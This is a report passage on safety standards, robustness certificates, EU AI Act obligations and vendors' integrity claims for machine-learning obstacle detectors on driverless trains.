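Car makers have the most complete guidance. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles and gives general guidance on architectures. Thomas and Conrad explain that it covers three sources of danger: an AI element whose output is not good enough, systematic errors in its development, and random hardware faults. EN 50129 does not cover the first. Automotive SPICE 4.0, a model for judging development processes, has added a group of processes for machine learning.

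A railway could adopt much of the procedure but little of the numerical evidence. A detector in a car can be adequate in a town if it recognises people at 80 m, but a train at 120 km/h needs to recognise them at 800 m.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, applies to safety functions in any industry. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), the report divides the making of an AI system into acquiring data, deriving knowledge from them and generating output. It advises developers to add protective architecture and monitoring, and notes that code coverage does not work for neural networks. It also classifies how much a safety function depends on AI. The classes range from AI that makes the decision itself, such as a neural network that triggers the brakes, to AI kept separate so that it cannot influence the safety function,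 as AutomatedTrain intended for the network that recognises high-visibility vests.

This classification would help an assessor decide how much evidence to demand, but a technical report contains only information, not requirements that a product could meet. A more detailed successor from ISO and IEC, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still under development in September 2026, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom.

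They also discuss ISO/IEC 24029, which concerns robustness. The mathematical side of this subject offers something that tests cannot, namely a guarantee for all small changes to an image. For an image x, a certificate c means that the network's answer f stays the same for every change δ smaller than c:

‖δ‖ < c ⟹ f(x) = f(x + δ).

One way to obtain c is to limit how much the network's output can change for a given change in the image. If a change of size d in the image can alter the output by at most K × d, then K is the Lipschitz constant. For example, if K is 1 and the network's score for "person" is 0.5 above the threshold, no image change smaller than 0.5 can make the network miss the person.

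How much protection this gives depends on how many pixels change. With brightness values from 0 to 1 and the usual measure of size, the square root of the sum of squares, a uniform change in all 8 million pixels of a large image may be at most

0.5 / √8,000,000 ≈ 0.00018

per pixel. That is about a twentieth of one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image, so a passing cloud exceeds it. If only the 27 pixels of a person 800 m away change, each may change by 0.096, or about 25 steps. This is some protection against sensor noise, but not against dusk or a dark coat. The certificate also applies to wrong answers, because a network can miss a person just as robustly as it detects one.

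The aviation industry has been working on ED-324, a process standard for developing and approving AI in aircraft and ground equipment. Its publishers planned to release it by the end of 2024 but had not done so when Thomas and Conrad checked in January 2025. Thomas and Conrad also mention an alternative from NASA that replaces detailed rules with three "overarching properties". The developer must show that the intended behaviour is the right one (intent), that the system implements it correctly (correctness), and that anything beyond it does no harm (innocuity). To show innocuity, a railway developer would have to directly address any behaviour of a network beyond what was intended, although explanation methods cannot reliably find such behaviour.

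### How the AI Act applies to trains

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues classify many railway applications as high-risk under the EU AI Act, a category with strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. This is correct for a train's obstacle detector, but the requirements apply to it only indirectly.

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU laws and needs an independent assessment. Directive (EU) 2016/797 on railway interoperability is one of these laws, so a neural network that triggers a train's emergency brake is high-risk. However, almost none of the Act's requirements apply directly to railways, because they are in Section B of its Annex I, together with cars and aircraft. The requirements do apply directly to manufacturers of products in Section A, such as machinery and toys.

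Article 106 of the AI Act amends the rail interoperability directive so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under the directive that concern AI safety components. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The rules include the technical specifications for interoperability, which every new main-line train has to meet. A manufacturer will therefore encounter the requirements once the Commission has written them into those specifications.

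The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act postpones the duties for high-risk AI. According to the National Law Review, they now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date matters less to train makers than to manufacturers of products listed in Section A, because the date alone does not make the Act's product requirements apply to trains.

The Commission will have to interpret some requirements for railways. Human oversight is the hardest, because under GoA 4 nobody on board watches the track. If a remote operator needs five seconds to understand a scene and react, a train at 120 km/h travels 167 m in that time. Oversight could instead mean that people decide in which conditions the train may run and examine its records afterwards. This would be compatible with driverless operation but would not prevent an individual collision.

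### Approved functions, driver assistance and vendors' claims

No ML obstacle detector appears to have been approved anywhere for a safety function on open track. The best evidence is a statement by Lefebvre Renard and colleagues that the railway industry currently applies AI only where it is not safety-critical. Alstom sells trains and signalling worldwide and would have good reason to mention an exception. However, the statement is a general one, made in a paper about methods rather than a survey of national authorities.

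Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains on open track in Western Australia without such a detector since 2018. The trains cross a remote, sparsely populated region, so they rarely encounter people. Their approval is therefore not a precedent for approving a neural network that has to find people beside a European commuter line.

Boucault and colleagues distinguish an algorithm that affects safety without systematic human intervention from one that informs a person who then decides. An authority can approve the second kind, which includes driver assistance, on the basis that the driver remains responsible for watching the track, so the detector may miss obstacles that the driver would still see.

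This reasoning fails if drivers begin to rely on the alerts. Suppose, as an invented example, that drivers miss 10% of obstacles and the assistant independently misses 20%, so together they miss 2%. If drivers stop watching and only respond to alerts, they miss 20%, twice as many as without the assistant. Boucault and colleagues point out that an operator cannot question a warning that never appears. They also want operators to have the skills and tools to judge the output, but judging it is difficult in the few seconds available. A detector's good record as an assistant therefore does not show that it could replace the driver.

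Product descriptions can blur this distinction. Siemens Mobility's *Perception systems for railways* states that its on-board system classifies objects and can raise alerts or "trigger safety relevant actions", which describes what a customer can connect the system to. If the customer connects it to the emergency brake and removes the driver, the authority still has to approve the vehicle with that function.

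Claims about integrity levels need the same care, because a SIL applies to a complete safety function. A camera's computer may meet SIL 4 for random hardware faults while the network running on it misses one person in 20. According to CORDIS, SMART2, an earlier EU project on obstacle detection, drew up requirements in line with SIL 4 for the entire GoA 3 or GoA 4 system. Those requirements were a design target for a prototype. Rosic, Stamenkovic and colleagues, who analysed the European rules for certifying obstacle detectors, described the requirements for authorising automated trains as still under study.

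Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the hazard rate for SIL 4 as below 10⁻⁸ per hour. If that rate applied to obstacle detection itself, a train that encounters a person once every 4,000 hours could miss at most one person in 25,000. To demonstrate this directly, testers would need about 75,000 independent encounters without a miss. A buyer who reads "SIL 4" in a brochure can therefore ask which function the rating covers, under what conditions it holds and who assessed it.

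Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare mismatched quantities when they argue that an accuracy of 80% to 99% falls short of the tolerable hazard rates. Accuracy is the share of images or objects that a system classifies or detects correctly, and hazard rates are per hour, so comparing them requires knowing how many images or objects the system encounters per hour.
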